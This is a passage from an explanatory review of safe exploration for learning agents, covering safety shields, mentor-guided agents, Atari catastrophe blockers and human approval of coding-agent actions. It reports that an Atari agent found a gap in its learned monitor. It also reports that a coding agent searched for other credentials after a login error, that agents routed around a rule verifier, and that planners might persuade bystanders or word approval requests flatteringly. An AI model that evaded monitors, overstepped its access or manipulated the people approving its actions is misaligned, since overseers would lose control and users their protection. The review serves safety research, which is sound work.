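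*Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) reports a related problem in simulated drones. Its filter changes each command just enough to keep the drone within its limits, using a learned model of how the drone responds and a margin for the model's errors. The margin was meant to cover 95% of errors, and did for the policy that had collected the data, but it covered as few as 3% for some newly trained policies. The original policy had varied its commands so little that the model got the effect of one motor backwards. The filter needed data from bolder experiments to make later ones safe, and larger random variations in the commands during data collection raised coverage to between 88% and 96% on the drone tasks.

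With the improved method, agents on six tasks never broke a limit that the filter protected. The guarantee covers only limits that someone has encoded. On simulated walking and running tasks, the filter still let agents exceed their speed limit on up to 2.4% of steps, and agents lost most of their reward when the margin was large enough to certify compliance.

Preparing the shield in advance can also reduce the danger of early learning. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), simulated vehicles had to keep away from a military zone and, during school hours, a school. When the designers trained the shield's danger predictor in advance, there were almost no violations. When the predictor learned during the task instead, there were 87% and 83% fewer violations than with two unshielded methods, but some still occurred while it learned.

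The most convincing recent result on a real robot starts from a policy that is already cautious. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. They first trained a slow but safe driver in a simulator. On the real track, the car still received a bonus for visiting situations that its model predicted poorly, but before each action it added the safety cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the safe driver took over after that action. If the sum reached the budget, the safe driver took over immediately. In five repetitions, the car stayed within its budget throughout learning and ended up with about twice the safe driver's reward.

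That budget applies to average cost, so it doesn't rule out an occasional collision. The proof assumes that the starting driver is safe and that the car's uncertainty estimates are accurate. Wendl and colleagues leave learning without resets and strict limits on particular situations for later work.

This kind of restraint tends to slow learning even when it works. In *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that an established safety layer for robots hampers exploration most early in training. The layer weakens movements away from a boundary as well as towards it, so the robot has trouble leaving the boundary. They sped up learning by making the layer act only on movements towards the boundary. Their safety guarantee assumes a perfect model of the robot and its limits.

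A shield is easier to inspect directly than a belief or a learned habit, because the shield is a separate program that logs what it blocks. Kushwaha and Biron also test the finished system on new episodes and calculate an upper bound on the probability that an episode is unsafe, without assuming that the model is right. Of 120 policies trained by other methods, 78 passed on their own and 114 passed with the filter added. But such a test risks causing the accidents it counts, so for serious hazards it has to run in a simulator.

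### Software agents

Shields for software agents have a weaker record. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open language models on customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, with rules about what to check before changing an account. Some of the 2,970 episodes included a verifier, which reviewed each proposed action and sent back those that broke the rules. It caught up to 94% of the forbidden actions it reviewed. But in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without a violation. The share they completed by breaking a rule also barely changed in most settings. With the verifier, the systems processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text.

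These models rarely completed a task safely even without the verifier, so the verifier can't be the only cause of their failures. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, attributes the result to the agents finding other unsafe routes. The review rates the certainty of this evidence as very low because it comes from one study that nobody has repeated.

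A small test of agents that operate a computer suggests the same. In *OSGuard* (2026), agents completed their tasks unsafely in 37.8% of runs without a guardrail and 33.3% with one, and safely in 62.2% of runs either way. The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe one, stopped another unsafe run, and stopped a run that would have succeeded safely.

A shield can also interfere with harmless work. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026), a simulated planner given malicious instructions reached a forbidden state in 6 of 12 episodes without a shield. The shield refused an average of 2.4 actions in episodes with such instructions and 4.6 in ordinary ones. It typically added two tool calls and one round of planning.

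### Permitted ways to the same answer

A constraint covers only the hazards that someone has specified. For example, a limit on machine jams doesn't stop an agent from flooding the flat downstairs. Returnability requires the designer to define only what counts as home, but it also misses some hazards. An agent that floods the flat and carries on using the machine still counts as having returned home, and an experiment can harm a person without affecting the agent's ability to return.

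Describing the hazards is difficult. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, language models translated ordinary instructions into a formal planning language correctly only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time. A shield that enforces a mistranslated rule without error can still permit the experiment the rule was supposed to prevent.

Engineers can make some experiments reversible instead of forbidding them. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that saves the state of a computer so that an agent can try something and then undo it. Such a system gives a planner more reason to experiment. If the agent could save the button machine's state, press the untested button, look at the result and restore the machine, it would expect 550 from its 1,000 presses instead of 500, without risking a permanent jam. The designer would have to be sure that restoring the machine undid everything that mattered,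 because some effects, such as a sent email, remain after a computer is restored.

A planner that can't run a forbidden experiment still has reasons to want the result. If a visitor pressed the untested button first, the agent's expected total would rise from 500 to 539, even allowing for a possible jam. An agent under a limit that covers only its own presses would therefore give up as much as 39 to persuade a visitor to press. The designer could extend the limit to any jam the agent helps cause, but then the agent would have to predict how its words would affect visitors, and the limit would depend on those predictions.

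The limit can even give the agent a reason to investigate the risk. Suppose the 0.02 risk is an average, and the agent thinks it equally likely that the true risk is 0 or 0.04. An unconstrained planner would test the button in either case, so it gains nothing by finding out the true risk. An agent with a limit of 0.01 can't test until it knows that the risk is 0, so finding out is worth about 24.8 to it. Reading the manual would be a harmless way to find out, but the designer would need another rule to stop the agent from taking the machine apart.

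## Letting humans choose or approve experiments

A designer who can't list every hazard in advance can have a person decide on each experiment as it comes up. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* gives one argument for doing so. It proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment must try everything, and so ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

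### Trying everything

An environment is computable if a program could calculate the probabilities of what happens next. Cohen, Catt and Hutter call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best it could get from its current situation. This requirement is modest, since even an agent in a trap, where no action would help, meets it.

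The theorem also assumes that the real environment contains no heaven, meaning that no course of action leads to almost maximal reward for ever. Then any event will, with probability 1, either happen or go permanently out of the agent's reach. The agent is therefore either destroyed or eventually left with no recognisable chance of destroying itself. Cohen, Catt and Hutter count the second outcome as incapacitation, since an advanced agent that can act freely in the real world would normally have some way of destroying itself.

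To see why, suppose the agent tries some course of action a few times and then never again, although it keeps getting the opportunity. Imagine a second world identical to the real one, except that one more try would bring maximal reward forever. The agent's experience fits both worlds equally well, so it behaves the same way in both. In the second world, it therefore passes up maximal reward at every opportunity, which an asymptotically optimal agent cannot do. Such an agent must keep trying every course of action. If one of them destroys the agent with a probability of at least ε each time, the chance of surviving k tries is at most (1 − ε)^k, which approaches zero as k grows. With ε = 0.01, the chance of surviving 500 tries is less than 1%.

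The proof is nearly the reverse of Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, which stops an agent from exploring by making it expect an imaginary hell. In this proof, the possibility of an imaginary heaven is enough to keep the agent exploring forever.

The theorem doesn't apply to a Bayes-optimal agent, because such an agent doesn't have to become optimal everywhere and can stop exploring, as in the example given earlier of the risky action from Cohen, Catt and Hutter. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never find out.

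However, an agent that may stop exploring isn't guaranteed to do well in every environment. Its early exploration can also be dangerous, as when the planner risked jamming the button machine.

### Mentee

Cohen, Catt and Hutter therefore designed an agent called Mentee, which has a more modest guarantee and hands its exploration to a mentor. Mentee holds beliefs about both the environment and the mentor's policy. At each step, it lets the mentor choose the action with probability

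Σ_m Σ_k 1/(m²(m + 1)) × min(1, (η/m) × V_{m,k}),

where m runs over all whole numbers from 1 and k from 0 to m − 1. V_{m,k} is how much Mentee expected, k steps ago, to learn from m steps under the mentor's control. The designer sets η, and a higher η makes Mentee defer more often. The older estimates keep the probability up for a while, so that the mentor has some chance of finishing an investigation that takes several steps.

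The button machine can illustrate the formula. As before, this section's figures for the machine are illustrative calculations. Suppose the discount factor is 0.8, so that Mentee has no reason of its own to test the untested button. It assigns a 10% chance that the button is good and a 50% chance that the mentor is someone who would press it. Mentee then expects to learn about 1.23 bits from one step under the mentor's control, 1 bit about the mentor and 0.23 about the button. With η = 0.1, it hands over control about 7% of the time. Once the mentor has acted, Mentee has little left to learn and soon stops deferring.

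Like the pessimistic agent, Mentee has two long-run guarantees. The probability that it defers to its mentor falls to zero, and it does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position. Both require the true environment and the mentor's true policy to be among those it considers. The probability of deferring falls to zero because Mentee has a finite amount to learn, and it would gain infinite information if that probability kept returning to some fixed level above zero. Its reward catches up with the mentor's because it learns to predict accurately what following the mentor would bring, so it would find out if its own plan were worse and switch. The mentor has to be safe but doesn't have to be good at the task.

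Cohen, Catt and Hutter tested Mentee on a 10 by 10 grid. Each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap and a 20% chance of holding a dispenser. A trap gave a reward of −30 at every step from then on, and a dispenser gave a reward of 1 three times in four. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to its mentor on about 7% of steps.

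This example demonstrates the theorem well, but it leaves out a problem that matters more for restraining a planner. When Mentee isn't deferring, it follows the Bayes-optimal plan, which includes any test it expects to be worthwhile. On the button machine with γ = 0.99, Mentee would press the untested button itself the first time it had control. The mentor takes over exploration that a Bayes-optimal planner would have skipped, but the agent still does the instrumental exploration. Cohen, Catt and Hutter acknowledge that Mentee could still destroy itself while following its own plan.

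The grid could hardly have exposed this problem, because Mentee's own plan was to stay off unknown squares. It initially treated a trap as at least as likely as a dispenser on any square, and the penalty for a trap was far larger than any reward a dispenser could ever give. The pessimistic agent avoids the problem by judging its own actions by their worst plausible result.

### Acting only on precedent

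Plaut and colleagues close the gap differently, starting with an ordinary learning algorithm that proposes an action. The agent then looks for the most similar past situation in which the mentor took that action. If that situation differs from the present one by more than a set threshold, the agent asks the mentor what to do and follows the answer. This agent would never try an untested action before the mentor did, however much it expected to gain.

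The method relies on local generalisation, which means that an action that was safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. For example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably carries about the same risk of cancer as a 3.1 mm spot. Under standard assumptions, the agent's average shortfall against the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help both provably shrink to zero, even when mistakes are irreversible.

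That rate can fall very slowly. The number of questions over T steps grows roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constants, a million steps would require about 32,000 questions with one dimension, but more than half a million with ten. The agent must also measure the similarity of situations perfectly. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting the agent with existing data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

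### The price of a question

A planner will sometimes ask a human even without a rule requiring it to. Suppose a person near the original button machine knows whether the untested button is good. Asking them lowers the agent's total reward by 0.1, and the agent gets the answer before its next press.

| Presses left | Value of asking | Value of pressing the untested button |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.35 |
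| 5 | 0.15 | −0.20 |
| 9 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

With 20 presses left, the planner asks, because the expected gain is 0.90 from asking and 0.55 from pressing. Nine times out of ten it then hears that the button is a dud and never presses it. Letting the agent ask at a small loss of reward therefore prevents most of the tests without changing its goal, patience or beliefs. It also makes the agent seek information more often, since asking is worthwhile with as few as three presses left, while pressing is worthwhile only with at least ten.

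The person doesn't have to be infallible. If they are right 90% of the time, asking is still worth about 0.76, and asking beats pressing as long as they are right more than about 76% of the time. The answer also has to come quickly. If the agent uses the safe button while it waits, each press of delay loses 0.05, so an answer that takes more than seven presses to arrive is worth less than an immediate test.

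Asking a person what an action does helps only if somebody knows the answer. If nobody has ever pressed a button, the agent can only ask for permission to press it, and getting permission doesn't reveal what the button does. A planner therefore gains nothing by asking unless something would otherwise stop it from pressing the button. Approval needs an enforcement mechanism, such as a shield that blocks the press until a person agrees.

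Trained agents don't necessarily ask when a planner would. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gives agents software and database tasks, each missing three to five pieces of information. The agent has to find each gap and ask about it separately. Its score depends on both how many gaps it asks about and how many of its questions were necessary, so it can't do well by asking about everything. Training agents on a version of this score improved both measures and raised the share of tasks they passed.

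Some evidence suggests that coding agents already ask questions quite often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that on complex tasks its coding agent, Claude Code, stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it. Among developers who used Anthropic's models through its programming interface, people oversaw 87% of the actions on simple tasks in some way, but only 67% on complex ones. Unfamiliar experiments are presumably most likely to come up in complex tasks.

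### Choosing and vetoing

Mentee's mentor chooses the exploratory actions. A person could instead let the agent propose actions and veto the dangerous ones. Cohen, Catt and Hutter think a veto is better if the person can recognise risky actions as they arise, because it barely disturbs an agent that is otherwise doing well. But someone may avoid a dangerous series of actions only because it is too complicated or unfamiliar for them to think of, and they might not see the danger if an agent proposed it. A mentor who chooses the actions needs safe habits but doesn't have to judge such plans.

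The drawback of letting the mentor choose is that the agent learns only from experiments the mentor would run. If the mentor never presses the untested button, the agent may never find out that it is good.

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried the veto on three Atari games. A person watched every frame for about four and a half hours, with the game slowed down. When the agent was about to cause what the researchers had defined as a catastrophe, the person substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. The researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions, which then permanently replaced the person.

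The catastrophes were simple. In Pong, the agent had to keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it had to avoid shooting its own barriers. The agents caused no catastrophes in either game and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when the researchers connected it to other agents, including one trained to seek catastrophes out.

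Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. A large penalty alone reduced the number but never brought the rate to zero. In Pong, this seems to be because agents forget. Once an agent avoids a mistake, it is no longer reminded how bad the mistake is, and further learning can erase what it learned. After one agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and 0.3. This suggests that a designer can't remove a veto after using it to teach an agent which experiments to avoid.

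Road Runner was harder. The catastrophe in that game was losing a life on the first level, and agents tend to learn that dying at the right moment lets them replay part of that level and earn more points than they would on the next. An early Blocker worked until about 16 million frames into training, when the agent found a corner of the screen where the Blocker failed to detect the danger. Deaths then rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training data, and the retrained version cut the rate from 0.002 deaths per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

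So the agent's random exploration had become a search for gaps in the Blocker. A planner that expected to gain from a forbidden test could look for them on purpose.

### What the watching costs

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person takes to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations for every attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of attempted catastrophes that the Blocker needs to learn from. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which comes to about four and a half hours.

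Training a Blocker takes longer as the agent gets safer, because ρ, the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, rises. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden area, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. Training a Blocker on that agent from the start would have taken about 110 days. Saunders and colleagues estimate at least a year for Montezuma's Revenge, a larger game in which an agent might need 100 million frames to find all the ledges it could fall from.

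They suggest reducing the labour by having the agent seek out catastrophes early, while a person is watching, or by calling the person only when the agent gets near something unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues later formalised an idea similar to the second, which works only if the agent always notices when a dangerous situation is new.

The method also needs an environment slow enough for a person to step in. Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that the overseer could prevent at the last moment. Many experiments don't allow this, because the harm may follow from an action that looked routine hundreds of steps earlier.

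*UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a learned agent that decides when to interrupt a robot, what the robot should do instead, and when to give back control. In earlier systems, a human operator generally had to make these decisions. Unlike the Blocker, the agent keeps learning as the robot learns, and a person can still take over as a last resort.

### How often people say yes

The largest test of human approval so far has come from coding agents, which ask their users before running commands or changing files. The user's approval decides whether an action goes ahead, whereas in MONA approval was a reward during training. Coding agents do explore for instrumental reasons. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error partway through a task and, without asking for help, began searching files and settings for other credentials it could use.

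According to the same post, users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Most requests are for routine, harmless commands, so a high rate isn't alarming in itself. But users rejected 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presented for approval. They may find a plan easier to judge than a single command, or they may disagree with plans more often.

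Anthropic also tested people's attention more directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

An automated reviewer, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making the case for its own product. The testers also weren't working on code they cared about, so users protecting their own work might do better. Fatigue made testers miss more of the dangerous commands, but it can't be the whole explanation, because even those who had seen few requests missed most of them.

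A request for approval may leave out information that people need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files, and weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effects. For example, approving a command that runs a script approves whatever the script contains. An untested experiment is even harder to review, because its effects may be unknown.

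People also approve overreach when they can plainly see what it is. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of errands. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group decided whether to approve each action. Another saw only the actions that an automated reviewer referred to them. A third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

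| Design | Requests per person | Share of overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18 | 60% |
| Automated reviewer refers some actions | 10 | 54% |
| Standing rules set by the user | 11 | 40% |

The automated reviewer referred all seven of the excessive actions to a person, and people then approved 46% of them, so in this study noticing the overreach wasn't enough to stop it. The standing rules did worst because people chose "ask" for 81% of them and then usually said yes. They still did worse when counting the strictest people, who had chosen "never" and so dropped out of the later approvals. In that whole group, 17 of 35 people let the assistant read the bank transactions, compared with 12 of 34 in the group asked to approve every action.

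Nothing was at stake in the simulation, and Yan assigned some later recruits only to the group with standing rules, so assignment wasn't fully random. But asking to read the bank transactions is close to the kind of request a planner would make. Reading them would help with the task, and the user had never agreed to it.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviews commercial systems and finds that the only alternative to frequent permission requests is often an automated reviewer that users can barely control. Such reviewers may also not see everything an agent does. In auto mode, for example, Claude Code can read and search files without any check because these actions don't change anything. This is sensible for protecting files, but it leaves a lot of information-gathering unchecked by either a person or the reviewer.

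### Reading too much into a yes

The agent also has to interpret an approval the way the person meant it. Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone further than its user wanted, and its reviewer let 17% through. In most of the failures Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but treated something the user had said earlier as consent. A person who approves one press of the untested button hasn't necessarily approved a second press, or a test of the button on the next machine.

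In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they handle permission requests. They recommend that systems let people specify whether they are rejecting one action or a whole approach. Otherwise, an agent told not to press a button with its own arm could reasonably propose pressing it with a stick. They also advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since someone may be approving out of tiredness.

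An agent that needs approval also has a reason to make its requests attractive. If a person would approve the button test 20% of the time after a plain description and 80% of the time after a flattering one, the flattering description adds 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33 to the planner's expected value. Anthropic's automated reviewer never sees the agent's own explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it. A human reviewer could also rely on a description written by someone else, but the agent may be the only one able to describe a new kind of experiment.

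An approval system records every request and answer, so an operator can easily check that it is running. It is harder to check whether reviewers consider each request carefully. The operator could occasionally insert fake dangerous requests, as Anthropic did, and count how many the reviewers reject. This would measure the reviewers' attention only to dangers that the operator already knows how to fake.
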